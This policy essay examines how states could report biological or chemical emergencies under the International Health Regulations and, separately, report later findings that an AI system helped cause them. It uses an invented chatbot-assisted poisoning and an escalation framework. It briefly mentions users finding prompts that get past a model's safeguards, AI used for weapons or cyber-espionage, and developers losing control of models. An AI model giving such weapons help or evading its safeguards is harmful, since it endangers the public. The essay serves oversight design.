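# Reporting a biological or chemical emergency at once and any AI involvement later

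## What states already have to report, and what counts as AI involvement

States report outbreaks and mass poisonings to the World Health Organization (WHO), the health agency of the United Nations, under binding rules called the International Health Regulations (2005), or IHR. These rules cover the illness and how to stop it, but contain no question about artificial intelligence (AI). If an AI system helped someone make a pathogen or a poison, investigators would probably learn of it well after the first patients reached hospital, and governments have no agreed way of telling each other about it. Three designs could provide one, each by building on existing reporting duties or working around them.

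### An invented case

An invented case begins in a port city in a country called State A. On day 1, the city's hospitals admit eleven people with a severe illness that doctors cannot explain, and three of them die. Tests for the usual infections come back negative. The cause could be a new infection or a poison. On day 2, a twelfth person falls ill after flying home to State C. State A's health ministry finishes its assessment on day 3.

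On day 24, police arrest a man with some laboratory training and seize equipment from a unit he had rented. On day 75, technicians unlock his laptop and find months of conversations with a commercial chatbot, some of them about laboratory methods. The chatbot's provider, which may hold its own records of the conversations, has its headquarters in State B.

So on day 3 the ministry knows enough to warn other countries but knows nothing about AI involvement. Even on day 75 the police know only that the man used a chatbot, not whether it helped him. The health alert is a state's first international report, limited to what others need in order to protect health. The AI finding is the state's later statement on whether and how an AI system contributed to the emergency. The forensic delay is the time between the first recognition of the emergency and an AI finding that the evidence can support.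 Here it has already reached 74 days, and the investigators have not started on the hard part, which is working out whether and how the chatbot helped.

Real alerts also go out before anyone knows the cause. On 2 May 2026, WHO was notified that an acute respiratory illness had killed two people and left one passenger critically ill on the cruise ship Hondius. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Current Hantavirus Outbreak and Considerations for Congress* (2026), the illness was only later confirmed to be the Andes strain of hantavirus, a virus that people generally catch from rodents. The first patient's symptoms had begun on 6 April, 26 days before the notification.

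### From assessment to follow-up

WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) contains the current text of the IHR. Under Article 6.1, a state first assesses an event on its territory using the "decision instrument", a flow chart in Annex 2. For an illness of unknown cause, the state answers four questions: whether the effect on public health is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk of international spread, and whether there is a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade. If the answer to any two is yes, the state must notify WHO. State A can answer yes to the first two on day 3 without knowing who or what made people ill.

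The state then has 24 hours to report any event that may amount to a public health emergency of international concern, which is an extraordinary event that puts other states at risk through the spread of disease and may call for a coordinated response. The 24 hours run from the assessment, not from the first patient, so State A's deadline falls on day 4. The 26 days on the Hondius do not by themselves show that any state broke the rule, because a government that assesses slowly can notify late and still meet the deadline.

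State A must also report the health measures it has taken. The IHR definition of a health measure excludes law enforcement and security measures, so State A doesn't have to report an arrest or a seized laptop under this part of the duty. A state with too little information to complete the flow chart "should" still keep WHO advised under Article 8, which used the word "may" before the 2024 amendments.

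After the alert, Article 6.2 requires the state to keep sending "timely, accurate and sufficiently detailed public health information available to it", with no end date. Where possible, this includes laboratory results, numbers of cases and deaths, and the "source and type of the risk". That last phrase is the closest the IHR come to covering AI. In ordinary public health use, a source is a well, an animal, a batch of food or a leaking laboratory. If an AI tool had helped the man alter a virus, State A would have to report how the alteration affected the virus's spread and which drugs work against it, as soon as it knew. But it could do so fully and truthfully without mentioning the software. A conversation in which a chatbot explained a method is even harder to describe as public health information, and Article 2 confines the IHR to public health risks. On the more natural reading, then,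 Article 6.2 covers some consequences of AI involvement but not the involvement itself.

Under Article 7, a state with evidence of an unexpected or unusual public health event, "irrespective of origin or source", must give WHO all relevant public health information. Negotiators argued over the quoted phrase in 2004–05. Because of it, State A cannot withhold its alert on the ground that the outbreak may be a crime.

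If State A does not report an event, WHO can act on reports from other sources. Article 10 then requires WHO to ask State A for verification. State A has 24 hours to reply or acknowledge the request, and to provide the health information it has. If State A turns down WHO's offer to work together on the assessment, WHO should share what it knows with other states when the size of the risk justifies it.

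Under Article 9.2, State C must also, as far as practicable, inform WHO within 24 hours of receiving evidence of a risk from abroad in the form of human cases, contaminated goods, or vectors, such as insects, that carry infection or contamination. The sick traveller is a human case, but a chat log on a server in State B fits none of these categories. Even if the provider had told State B's government on day 5 that a user had been asking alarming questions, Article 9.2 would not have required State B to pass that on to WHO. IHR duties depend on where illness or contamination turns up, and a provider's records will often be held elsewhere.

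One sentence in Article 11 goes beyond the immediate response by providing that WHO should give other states information that might help them prevent "similar incidents". An account of how an AI system had helped a poisoner would serve that purpose well, but WHO can pass on only what it has received, and no article obliges anyone to send it one.

### Poisons as well as infections

The IHR's definitions cover chemical events. "Disease" means any illness or medical condition, regardless of origin or source, that could seriously harm people. "Contamination" includes a "toxic agent or matter" on a body, a product or a vehicle. The 2024 amendments added a list of health products that emergencies may require, including antidotes and decontamination products.

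The rules fit chemical events less well in two ways. The amendments created a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", which requires a communicable disease, so a poisoning can never qualify. And a poisoning confined to one town poses little risk of international spread unless contaminated goods or people cross a border. State A would still have to notify, because a serious and unusual event already gets a yes on two of the four questions. The definitions, the four questions and the reporting articles do not refer to AI for either biological or chemical emergencies.

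### Passing a notification to a specialist body

The end of Article 6.1 bears directly on the AI problem. If a notification "involves the competency" of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear agency, or of another body set up by governments, WHO must "immediately notify the IAEA or, as appropriate, the other competent intergovernmental organization(s)" under the general cooperation clause in Article 14. For example, if State A's patients turned out to have radiation sickness, State A would send one notification to WHO, and WHO would notify the IAEA.

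A state does not have to work out which specialist body is competent before it reports, because WHO passes the report on. The 2005 wording named only the IAEA as a recipient, and the 2024 amendments added other organisations. For a chemical attack, the obvious recipient would be the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the chemical weapons treaty. Article 14.3 leaves WHO free to keep giving health advice and assistance, whoever else is involved.

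The clause has two weaknesses as a precedent for AI. First, WHO would need an organisation to notify, and no intergovernmental organisation has a mandate over AI comparable to the IAEA's over nuclear material. Second, the notification would need to contain some sign that AI was involved. Radiation leaves signs in the patient and on a detector within hours or days, but a chatbot's advice leaves none, so on day 4 WHO would have no reason to forward State A's alert to an AI body even if one existed.

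### Which states have these duties

*Update from the World Health Organization*, by two WHO officials, Shideed and Barragán Montes, counts 197 states parties to the IHR, including Palestine, which joined in December 2025. The 2024 amendments took effect on 19 September 2025 and apply to 184 of these states. The text as amended in 2022 still applies to nine: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Israel, Italy, the Philippines and the United States. Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia had rejected the 2022 amendments, so an older text applied to them. WHO gave those four until 19 March 2026 to reject the 2024 amendments, which would otherwise apply to them from 19 September 2026. The figure of 184 may therefore have risen since.

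The United States' position matters more than most countries' because many leading AI providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are based there. It has taken two separate steps away from WHO, which commentators often treat as one.

The first, in July 2025, was a formal rejection of the 2024 amendments (Kennedy and Rubio, *Joint Statement by Secretary of Health and Human Services Robert F. Kennedy*, 2025). In its press release, the government objected that the amended rules would let WHO order global lockdowns, although their text defines WHO's recommendations as "non-binding advice" (HHS, *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations*, 2025). It also accepted that, without a rejection, the amendments would have become binding regardless of its withdrawal from WHO.

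The second step was that withdrawal, which the government declared complete on 22 January 2026 in CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026). Lawyers dispute whether it took legal effect. When the United States joined in 1948, it reserved the right to leave on one year's notice, provided it paid its dues for the current fiscal year. Just Security's *Has the U.S. Actually Withdrawn from the World Health Organization?* puts the arrears at $133 million or more and concludes that the country is still legally a member. Other members also seem to regard it as one, since they agreed in May 2026 to suspend its vote from May 2027 if some $280 million stays unpaid, according to Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s*.

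The IHR can bind a state whether or not it belongs to WHO, so the membership dispute matters less for reporting than it might seem. Most of the evidence suggests that the United States is still a party to the IHR. Shideed and Barragán Montes list it among the nine parties on the 2022 text. According to The Peninsula, a WHO official stressed during the hantavirus outbreak that the country remains a party and described a good flow of information from its Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

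However, KFF's *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization* (2026), a health policy organisation's briefing, reports that the Trump administration has said the country will no longer be bound by the IHR at all. Elsewhere, KFF writes that the president's January 2025 order disclaimed only the revised IHR. This narrower account fits the July 2025 rejection better. Legally, the United States most likely still owes WHO notification within 24 hours, the follow-up under Article 6.2 and the information on unusual events under Article 7. The last two provisions are not among the changes reproduced in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), so rejecting the amendments did not affect them.

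How the US government would behave is less certain. KFF also reports that the government has been exploring bilateral agreements on outbreak information and a detection system separate from WHO's, so a future American alert might reach some governments but not others. If State B in the invented case were the United States, even perfect compliance with the IHR would not alert anyone to the provider's records.

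### Four kinds of AI involvement

No treaty defines AI involvement in a biological or chemical emergency. Any reporting rule would need a definition, and a single yes or no would group very different kinds of involvement together. Four kinds cover most cases. In the descriptions of these kinds, a "biological or chemical agent" is the germ or poison, and an "AI agent" is software that takes actions as well as producing text.

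- Advice to a person: a chatbot explains a method, corrects a mistake or helps with a plan, and a human being does the work.
- Design of an agent: a model proposes or alters the germ, toxin or chemical itself. The tool may be specialised scientific software with no chat window.
- Help with acquisition or production: a system finds suppliers, drafts orders that will not attract attention, or runs laboratory equipment.
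- Action by an AI agent: the software carries out steps on its own, such as placing orders or directing a contractor, with little or no human instruction at each step.

One emergency can involve several of these. The man in State A may have taken advice from a chatbot without designing anything. AI that hospitals or the ministry used to detect the outbreak does not count, because it did not contribute to the harm.

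"Contributed" also needs a threshold. A workable one is to count AI involvement when the system's output, or its own action, was part of a step that led to the harm. A state can describe separately how much difference the AI made. Investigators could almost never prove that a suspect would have failed without the chatbot, since much of what a chatbot explains is also in textbooks, so requiring that proof would be too strict. Counting every suspect who had used a chatbot would soon include nearly all of them.

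### Saying how firmly it is known

A finding about AI involvement also needs a confidence level. The five labels in the table have no legal standing. The first three follow epidemiologists' practice of sorting outbreak patients into suspected, probable and confirmed cases.

| Confidence level | Meaning | How it could arise in State A |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected | There are signs of AI involvement that nobody has yet tested | Police have found the chats but have not compared them with what the man did |
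| Probable | The evidence favours AI involvement, with real gaps | His notes follow the chatbot's answers, but a manual in his flat covers the same ground |
| Established | Separate lines of evidence agree | The provider's records, the laptop and the seized equipment all show him using a step the chatbot supplied |
| Excluded | Positive evidence shows that AI played no part | He had finished the work before he first used any AI system |
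| Undetermined | No other label fits, because the inquiry is too young or has run out of evidence | He wiped the laptop and the provider has deleted its records |

Each label applies to one kind of AI involvement, not to the whole emergency. State A, for example, might report advice as probable and design as excluded. "Excluded" is the label most open to abuse, because a government that would rather not investigate could be tempted to use it when the evidence supports only "undetermined". It is also hard to justify, because some models run on private computers and leave no records with any provider. Even if every company found no sign of involvement, AI could still have been used.

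### The three designs

Two parts of the three designs are already law: the alert under the International Health Regulations (IHR) and the consultation procedure under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons. The AI element is new in all three. Two-track reporting would require states to send the health alert at once and report any AI finding on a separate timetable, so that neither delays the other. An AI notification duty would require states to tell other states or an international body about a serious incident involving AI, whether or not there is a health alert. In a BWC consultation, states would raise questions about AI under Article V of the convention, which they can already use to raise problems with how the treaty is applied and try to resolve them.

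## The case for reporting the health emergency first and AI involvement later

The argument for two-track reporting is that the health information people need in the first few days should not wait for findings about AI involvement. The doctor in State C treating the sick traveller needs to know what the illness looks like, where he probably caught it, how many others have it and whether any treatment has worked. Customs officers need to know whether goods from the port are contaminated. None of them would act differently on learning that the person responsible had consulted a chatbot, and on day 3 nobody would know that yet.

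There are exceptions. If software had proposed a change to a toxin, the design file might help toxicologists choose an antidote. If an AI agent were still ordering chemicals, the police would have to stop it. Such facts about the poison or a continuing danger are urgent, and State A should share them the same day under any reporting design, but the account of how the tool contributed can wait.

WHO made much the same argument about chemicals and radiation in 2004, when it had to justify extending rules written for infections. It explained that a chemical or radioactive release often first appears as symptoms, sometimes before anyone knows the cause, so a system limited to known infections would assess such events badly. Fidler quotes this explanation in *From International Sanitary Conventions to Global Health Security*, a legal history of the IHR.

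The old IHR covered a short list of diseases such as cholera, plague and yellow fever, so a government needed a diagnosis before it had a duty to report. In 1998 WHO proposed that states report syndromes (patterns of symptoms) instead. By 2001 it had dropped that idea, partly because health workers in a field test had trouble reporting syndromes, and proposed that states notify any sufficiently serious event, whatever its cause. A government now needs to know much less before its duty to report begins. Requiring the first report to say whether AI was involved would reverse that change.

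### Deliberate release in the negotiations of 2004–05

The IHR negotiators had to decide whether a state should have to tell WHO if it suspected that an outbreak was an attack. That question is very like the one about AI involvement.

WHO's members had already adopted a non-binding resolution in 2002 on the health response to natural, accidental and deliberate releases. It urged states to have disease surveillance plans and to help one another, according to *Complementarity of International Instruments in the Field of Biosecurity*. Putting deliberate release into binding rules was harder. WHO's first full draft of those rules, in January 2004, contained an article on deliberate release. According to Fidler, the United States wanted to keep such a requirement at the first negotiating session that November. Brazil wanted to delete it, and so did Iran, speaking for the states in WHO's Eastern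 Mediterranean region.

Mary Whelan, the Irish diplomat who chaired the talks, writes in *Negotiating the International Health Regulations* (2008) that the core issue on scope was making the rules apply to both natural and non-natural outbreaks. This led delegates to discuss the deliberate release of biological, chemical and "radionuclear" (radioactive) agents, and the shortcomings of arms control treaties, particularly the Biological Weapons Convention.

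In January 2005 she offered a compromise text, WHO's *Review and approval of proposed amendments to the International Health Regulations* (2005). It had few square brackets, which diplomats put around wording they have not agreed on. One pair enclosed the definition of "disease" as an illness "caused by biological, chemical or radionuclear sources". Another enclosed all of Article 45, on suspected intentional releases. Under that article, a state with evidence of such a release on its territory would have given WHO all relevant public health information, materials and samples, but only in a manner "consistent with its national and international security and law enforcement requirements".

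Fidler records two objections to the article. Ten South American states, including Brazil, called it unnecessary because the ordinary duty to notify already covered any attack that posed an international health risk. Other critics worried about WHO's neutrality. In December 2004 a United Nations panel had recommended that WHO's head keep the Security Council informed about suspicious outbreaks. Graham Pearson, who was writing on the BWC at the time, warned that this was "treading on dangerous ground", because WHO's work depends on governments believing that it comes only to help. Whelan, who was trying to persuade more than 190 countries to accept binding rules voluntarily, also thought the prospect of Security Council action "problematic".

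In February 2005 an expert group made good progress on the decision instrument, but the political problem of non-natural events was still unresolved when the last session began on 12 May. Delegates settled it, along with all the other outstanding issues, in the early hours of 14 May.

They solved this by no longer mentioning intent. They removed the separate article on intentional releases and covered such releases in Article 7 with the phrase "irrespective of origin or source". The same phrase replaced the mention of biological, chemical and radionuclear sources in the definition of disease.

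Other changes between January and May support the same conclusion. The text agreed on 14 May, in WHO's *Revision of the International Health Regulations* (2005), adds the limit to public health risks and the exclusion of law enforcement from health measures. Article 7 as adopted, in WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005), no longer contains the request for materials and samples or the proviso about security and law enforcement. The negotiators widened the range of causes that the rules cover but narrowed what a state must report about them.

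Governments then disagreed about what the rules cover. In January 2007 the United States said that the duty to notify covers natural, accidental and deliberate releases, according to *International Health Regulations (2005)*, a page of the Dutch government's treaty database on Overheid.nl. Iran objected that June, saying that most states in the talks had "categorically rejected" writing that interpretation into the rules because they wanted to avoid confusion and overlap with other international bodies. Fidler thinks the American reading is correct, and the rules' definition of disease supports him. Both governments could accept the same text, probably because it never requires a state to call an outbreak an attack.

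This history is good evidence for the first track, in which states report the health emergency at once. States accepted a binding duty to report the health facts of a possible attack after the drafters removed the question of intent. But the history doesn't show that any state has reported sooner as a result.

The IHR negotiations are much weaker evidence for reporting AI involvement later, and may even count against it. The negotiators dropped the question of deliberate release rather than deferring it to a later report, and the IHR have no second stage at which a state must say whether an outbreak was an attack. A report of AI involvement would often amount to such a statement, because explaining how a chatbot helped someone poison people also reveals that the poisoning was deliberate. The states that resisted Article 45 would have similar reasons to resist this requirement, even if the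 report were due later and went to a body other than WHO.

Whelan's explanation of the success is also discouraging. She writes that governments agreed on the threat and the remedy, and she doubts they would agree again on a specific threat that affects countries differently. "We can unite against the fear of the unknown," she writes, but a real and present threat may divide governments. AI involvement is specific, and it affects states very unevenly because few of them host a large provider. The revision was also slow. It began in May 1995, and WHO's target date for finishing it slipped four times, from 1998 to 2004. Supporters of two-track reporting would do better to leave the IHR as they are and build the second track outside them.

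### Two systems that report in stages

Nuclear safety and civil aviation both have rules under which a state reports an accident before it can explain it.

In April 1986, the Soviet Union acknowledged the Chernobyl disaster only after monitors in Sweden picked up the radiation. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident followed that September. Under Article 2, a state must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and any states that are or may be physically affected of the accident. The notice must give the accident's nature, its time and, where appropriate, its exact location. The state must then "promptly" supply the available information that would help those states limit the consequences.

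Under Article 5, that information includes the facility involved, the character of the release, the weather, monitoring results and protective measures. It also includes the "assumed or established cause", so far as it is relevant to the spread of radiation across borders. The state must supplement this information "at appropriate intervals" until the emergency ends. The convention sets no deadline in hours or days for any of these steps.

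The phrase "assumed or established" is a useful precedent because it lets a government report a cause before it is sure, as long as it makes clear whether the cause is confirmed. But the duty to supplement the report covers only how the emergency develops, and the convention doesn't require a final account of why the accident happened. It also doesn't require states to report accidents with nuclear weapons, though Article 3 allows them to. As in 2005, the drafters kept the most sensitive subject out of the binding part.

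Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, does require a final account. Its deadlines are more exact:

- Under Chapter 4, the state where an aircraft crashes sends a notification with a minimum of delay. It sends whatever it has, does not wait for missing details, and forwards them later.
- Under Chapter 7, the state conducting the investigation sends a preliminary report within 30 days of the accident. Matters that directly affect safety go out as soon as they are known.
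- Under Chapter 6, that state publishes a final report as soon as possible and, if possible, within 12 months. If it can't, it publishes an interim statement on each anniversary of the accident, with the progress made and any safety issues raised.

The first notification goes to the states where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and to the operator's home state. For larger aircraft, it also goes to the International Civil Aviation Organization. Each of those states can appoint a representative to the investigation. This makes sense because the people who understand the aircraft may be on another continent. In a case involving a chatbot, State B is in the position of the state of design.

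Aviation differs from this case in two important ways. Crash investigators can read the manufacturer's name off the wreckage, whereas State A does not learn that a chatbot is relevant until day 75 and has no reason to contact State B in particular before then. The more serious difference is that an Annex 13 investigation aims only to prevent accidents and leaves blame to separate proceedings, while an AI finding would come mostly from a criminal investigation. Police and prosecutors often have good reasons not to disclose evidence before a trial, and a reporting deadline will not remove those reasons.

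### The design of the two tracks

The design below combines these parts. No treaty contains it, and the health alert is the only step that states are already obliged to take.

The health alert would stay as it is under the IHR, with no question about AI. It would give the place and time, the symptoms, the number of cases and deaths, any laboratory results, the suspected agent and route of exposure, the measures taken and the help needed.

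The second track should open when there is evidence that a person made, altered or released the agent, whether on purpose or in a laboratory accident. In State A, the equipment that police seize on day 24 is enough. The track should also open 60 days after the alert if nobody has explained where the illness came from. Suspicion of AI involvement would be a bad trigger, because police may not suspect it for months and a government that opened the track would be making an allegation. Opening the track for every health alert would produce many pointless reports about natural outbreaks.

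| Step | When it is due | In State A | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health alert | Within 24 hours of the assessment | Day 4 at the latest | WHO |
| Records hold | With the alert, if the cause is unexplained | Day 4 | Providers, through their home governments |
| Opening notice | When the trigger is met | Day 24 | Participating states |
| First AI statement | 30 days after opening | Day 54 | Participating states |
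| Interim statement | Six months after opening | About day 206 | Participating states |
| Closing statement | 12 months after opening | Day 389 | Participating states, with a public summary |

Every statement after the opening notice would include a date and a confidence level for each kind of AI involvement. On day 54 State A has a suspect and a locked laptop, so it would report all four kinds as "undetermined". By about day 206 it has had the chats for four months and could report advice as "suspected", or as "probable" if the suspect's notes follow the chatbot's answers. If it discovered before then that the chatbot had described a second poison that police had not found, it would report this at once, as Annex 13 requires for urgent safety matters.

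Governments need to be able to report AI involvement as "undetermined". Otherwise, a government with no evidence by the deadline would have to miss it or guess, and "excluded" is a convenient guess. A state that reports "undetermined" should have to list what its investigators tried, including which devices they examined, which providers they asked and which replied. Other governments could then tell whether the state had searched and found nothing or had never searched.

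The closing date prevents another evasion, which is to keep the investigation open indefinitely and never report a finding. After 12 months State A would have to give its best answer, even if that answer was "undetermined", and it could reopen the matter if new evidence appeared. If a trial was still under way, State A could state its confidence level and withhold the evidence until the trial ended.

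The right-hand column of the table is the weakest part of the design. There is no international AI body to receive the AI statements, so for now governments would have to send them directly to each other, through contact points that each had named in advance. The provider's home state would get the fullest version, since it can compel the company to produce records. WHO would get a copy only if something in a statement changed the health advice.

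No version of the report should explain the method. Knowing exactly which laboratory step a chatbot had supplied would help someone planning another poisoning, so the public summary would give little more than the kind of AI involvement and the confidence level.

### A records hold before anyone is accused

Saving the evidence is the only AI-related step that can't wait for the second track. If the provider deletes old conversations on a schedule, some of the man's may disappear between day 4 and day 75. In aviation, Chapter 3 of Annex 13 requires the state where an accident happened to protect the evidence from the start, before anyone knows what will matter, and nobody regards recovering a flight recorder as an accusation against the pilot. A records hold should be just as routine. It would go out automatically with every alert about a serious illness that doctors couldn't explain, so that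 sending one implied nothing about AI.

Existing law comes close to providing this. Under Article 16 of the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a state's authorities must be able to have specified computer data preserved for up to 90 days, renewable. Article 29 lets one state ask another to arrange this, but the request must identify the offence and the data. State A can't do that on day 4, when it hasn't identified an offence or a suspect and doesn't know which company to ask. From day 24 it has a name and can use these powers.

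A hold on day 4 would therefore have to cover many more people and demand much less of the companies. The most defensible version would ask providers to stop deleting conversations that their own safety systems had flagged for dangerous biology or chemistry. Nobody outside the company would see them without a legal order. This hold would miss the conversations of a careful user whose questions about laboratory methods had looked innocent. A hold on all conversations would include them, but it would also preserve millions of other people's private conversations because of an illness that will usually turn out to be natural.

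Confidentiality is also a problem. Under Article 11.2 of the IHR, WHO generally does not share a state's notification with other states until certain conditions are met, such as WHO confirming international spread. If the hold notice named the port city and the symptoms, companies would learn of the outbreak before most governments did. The notice should therefore give a date and a reference number but not the place or the illness. Companies could still act on it, because a hold on flagged conversations applies everywhere.

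The Hondius outbreak is a fair test of the idea. Nobody knew the cause when WHO received the notification, so a hold would have gone out. It would have lapsed once laboratories confirmed hantavirus and nothing pointed to a deliberate act. Providers would have kept some old records a little longer without anyone reading them.

One such episode imposes little burden, but they would happen often. Fidler reports that WHO's outbreak network identified and investigated 538 outbreaks of international concern between January 1998 and March 2002, or about ten a month. If only one in ten had begun without an explanation, a new hold would have gone out about once a month, and if each lasted 90 days, at least one would nearly always have been in force. It would be simpler to require providers to keep flagged biological and chemical conversations for a fixed period, say two years, whether or not there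 was an outbreak. State A would then need only the targeted request on day 24. The day-one hold makes most sense as a stopgap for countries without such a rule.

### One form with an extra box

A sceptic could agree that the health alert must not wait but still see no need to report AI involvement separately. WHO could add an optional box to the notification form, marked "AI involvement unknown", which an official could tick in a second without delaying the alert. This would require no new contact points or second procedure, and the box might remind investigators to check the suspect's computer.

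Any delay would come from the people who must approve the form, not from the time it takes to fill in. Health ministries can often answer questions about symptoms and case numbers themselves. Whether someone used AI to make a weapon is a question for police and intelligence agencies, and in some governments they would expect to see the form before it was sent, even if the answer was "unknown". The 24-hour limit would not prevent this delay if the government put off finishing its assessment until the agencies had cleared the form.

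The history of Article 45 gives some support to this worry. Draft rules that included a direct question about intentional release made the duty subject to security and law enforcement requirements. That proviso was removed along with the question. This evidence is only indirect, because the drafts do not show how long clearance would have taken.

The other reason to report AI involvement separately is that a box for it on the alert would make the alert look political. If the box is optional, most officials will leave it blank for an ordinary outbreak, and a tick beside "unknown" will look like a hint of foul play. If every state must tick it every time, the tick will convey no information.

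States do react to this kind of wording. *Global Health Security and Its Discontents* (Kamradt-Scott, 2015) reports that a European Union representative tried to insert the phrase "global health security" during talks on sharing influenza viruses in November 2007. Indonesia, India, Brazil and Thailand were among the countries that rejected it after heated argument, and the framework that states agreed in 2011 leaves it out. The dispute had begun over access to vaccines, and the phrase became another point of disagreement. Kamradt-Scott also cites Jin and Karackattu, who argue that developing countries cooperate less with WHO's surveillance when they think it serves the security of rich countries. Their argument about motives is plausible, but it doesn't show that a box on a form would slow an alert.

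The box also poses a legal problem. The IHR cover only public health risks, so a government that disliked the question could object that WHO had no authority to ask it.

A single form would work well in some cases. Where a health ministry can notify WHO without anyone else's approval, the argument about clearance does not apply. Separate reports also achieve little when the AI link is known from the start. If a laboratory's AI-controlled equipment released a toxin and the laboratory reported it that afternoon, State A could put everything in one message, and splitting it would only add paperwork.

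For the harder cases, the sceptic could add a date to the form by which the state must replace "unknown" with a confidence level. That would fix the box's most practical defect, that nobody has to come back to it. The form would then have a second deadline, and it would soon need a different recipient, since WHO has no use for most AI findings. This would be two-track reporting, except that the AI question would still be on the first page, where it can complicate clearance and can't yet be answered usefully.

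## The case for a separate duty to report AI involvement

Two-track reporting starts when people fall ill. But the first evidence of a planned poisoning may be a conversation on an AI provider's servers, before hospitals have anything to report. That conversation could trigger a separate duty to report AI involvement.

### A warning before anyone is ill

Suppose that, thirty days before the first patients in the invented case reached hospital, the chatbot provider's safety software had flagged a conversation in which the chatbot helped the man with a step towards making a weapon. Suppose also that an employee had read the conversation, closed his account and told the government of State B.

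Neither the IHR nor two-track reporting would require State B to pass this on, because nobody is ill. Under an AI notification duty, State B would have to tell State A within, say, 48 hours, and State A's police would have about four weeks to find the man before he hurt anyone. This is the best argument for a separate duty, because an AI finding that arrives after the poisoning can only help to prevent the next one.

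GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won't* mentions in passing Anthropic's disclosure that military researchers tried to use its AI to create biological weapons. If such researchers worked for State A's army, notifying State A would mainly warn the researchers, so State B would need the freedom to notify other governments instead.

Hardly anyone outside the company can see such a signal. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, call this "detection asymmetry". The developers who can see the danger have the least incentive to report it, and the people who could judge the harm cannot see what led to it. Gomez and colleagues conclude that companies should be required to report. Their argument covers only reports to the company's own government, but if the user lives in another country, a second report has to be sent there.

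False alarms are a serious problem at this stage. Most people who ask a chatbot about toxins are harmless, such as students, doctors, novelists, and parents whose child has swallowed something. If State B forwarded every flagged conversation, State A's police would soon stop reading them. The duty should apply only when the model has given real help and there is some sign of a harmful purpose. A specialist in State B's government should check both conditions before State B sends anything abroad.

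Some innocent users would still be reported despite that check, and a few of them would live under governments with weak courts. One safeguard is to leave names out of the notice and send them through police channels, where a judge can review the request. State A would then learn at first only that someone on its territory may be making a weapon. If the police channel takes a month to provide the name, the early warning is worth very little.

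### What other governments could do with the warning

People in dozens of countries may use the same model as the man in State A. If he has found a prompt that gets past its safeguards, someone in State D can use it the next day. When the model runs only on the provider's servers, the provider can fix this without a treaty. Notification matters more when the provider is slow, when its fix only partly works, or when the model is "open-weight", meaning that anyone can download it and run a private copy that the developer cannot fix. Other governments could still warn chemical suppliers and ask their police to look for similar cases.

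A health channel is badly suited to this work. WHO has no mandate to ask about a chatbot that has not caused any illness, and its epidemiologists do not test AI models. Several governments have AI safety institutes that test them. With the transcript, an institute could put the same questions to the model and see whether it gives the same help. The institute would need a biologist or a chemist to judge how good the help was, but would not need to know how the man used it.

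Much of what other governments need therefore doesn't depend on whether the chatbot contributed to State A's emergency. Investigators may take months to work that out, but an institute could probably find out within days whether the model still helps would-be poisoners, and State D needs that answer first.

### Eight criteria for an international response

Gomez and colleagues wrote their paper for a taskforce run by Arcadia Impact, in collaboration with The Future Society. They set out to decide which AI incidents call for an international response, and presented the same framework under another title, *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026). It is a flow chart, and an assessor goes through its eight criteria in order:

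1. **AI causation.** Was AI a causal factor? The answer carries a confidence level.
2. **Scope.** Do existing rules exclude the incident, as they may for military systems?
3. **Immediate escalation.** Did a model assist with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Did someone steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model? Did the developer lose control of it?
4. **Pattern.** Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones, so that the assessor should treat them as a group?
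5. **Harm.** Has a recognised type of harm occurred, and has it reached one of the top two levels on a five-level scale?
6. **Spread.** Does containing the incident take international coordination?
7. **Irreversibility.** Would permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. **Near miss.** Has a narrowly averted incident revealed a weakness that other systems or countries share?

The outcome is "escalate" if the incident needs international coordination, "alert" if sharing information or offering support would be enough, and "discard" if it needs no international response.

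The third criterion matters most for biological and chemical weapons because it applies before any harm occurs. As Gomez and Machado explain in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, there is little time to intervene, and no single actor can see the whole path from the AI model to the victim. When a chatbot helps a poisoner, neither the company that saw the conversation nor the doctors who treat the victims will know what the other saw. The criterion is modelled on the IHR's short list of diseases, such as smallpox, that a state must report even if it has only one case.

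The team then tried the framework on ten incidents, classing five as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". The framework worked well when an incident was severe, had a clear beginning and obviously involved AI. In one case, a Chinese-linked group had used Anthropic's coding tool for cyber-espionage in several countries. Anthropic had detected the campaign, so AI's involvement was clear and the incident was immediately classed as "escalate".

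Ten incidents are a small sample, and the authors acknowledge that other assessors might judge some of them differently. Only one of the ten concerned a biological or chemical weapon.

### The ricin plot

That incident was an alleged plot in India to use ricin, a poison from castor beans that both the biological and chemical weapons treaties cover. Indian authorities disrupted it. Nobody had confirmed that AI played a part, and the accused already knew some toxicology. Gomez and colleagues classified it as "discard".

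The plot did not meet the first criterion because an assessor could not say that AI was a causal factor. It was therefore never assessed against the third, on help with weapons, or the eighth, on near misses, although a foiled ricin attack is a near miss in the ordinary sense. No other incident in the test involved such a weapon, so the rule that help with weapons should be escalated before anyone is hurt has not been tried on a real case.

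If the accused had no help from AI, "discard" was the right answer, because police forces and the weapons treaties already deal with ordinary poison plots. But the assessor did not know whether he had help, and the framework gave the same result for "we don't know" as it would have for "no". The accused's knowledge of toxicology makes it less likely that he needed a chatbot, but someone with training may still use one for the step he cannot do.

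In State A, the same filter would bring back the forensic delay that early escalation is supposed to avoid. From day 1 to day 74, an assessor would have to discard the case because nobody has any sign of AI involvement. On day 75 the police find the conversations, but they still cannot say that the chatbot was a causal factor, so the assessor would have to discard the case again. The case could use the fast route for weapons assistance only after the slowest part of the investigation was over.

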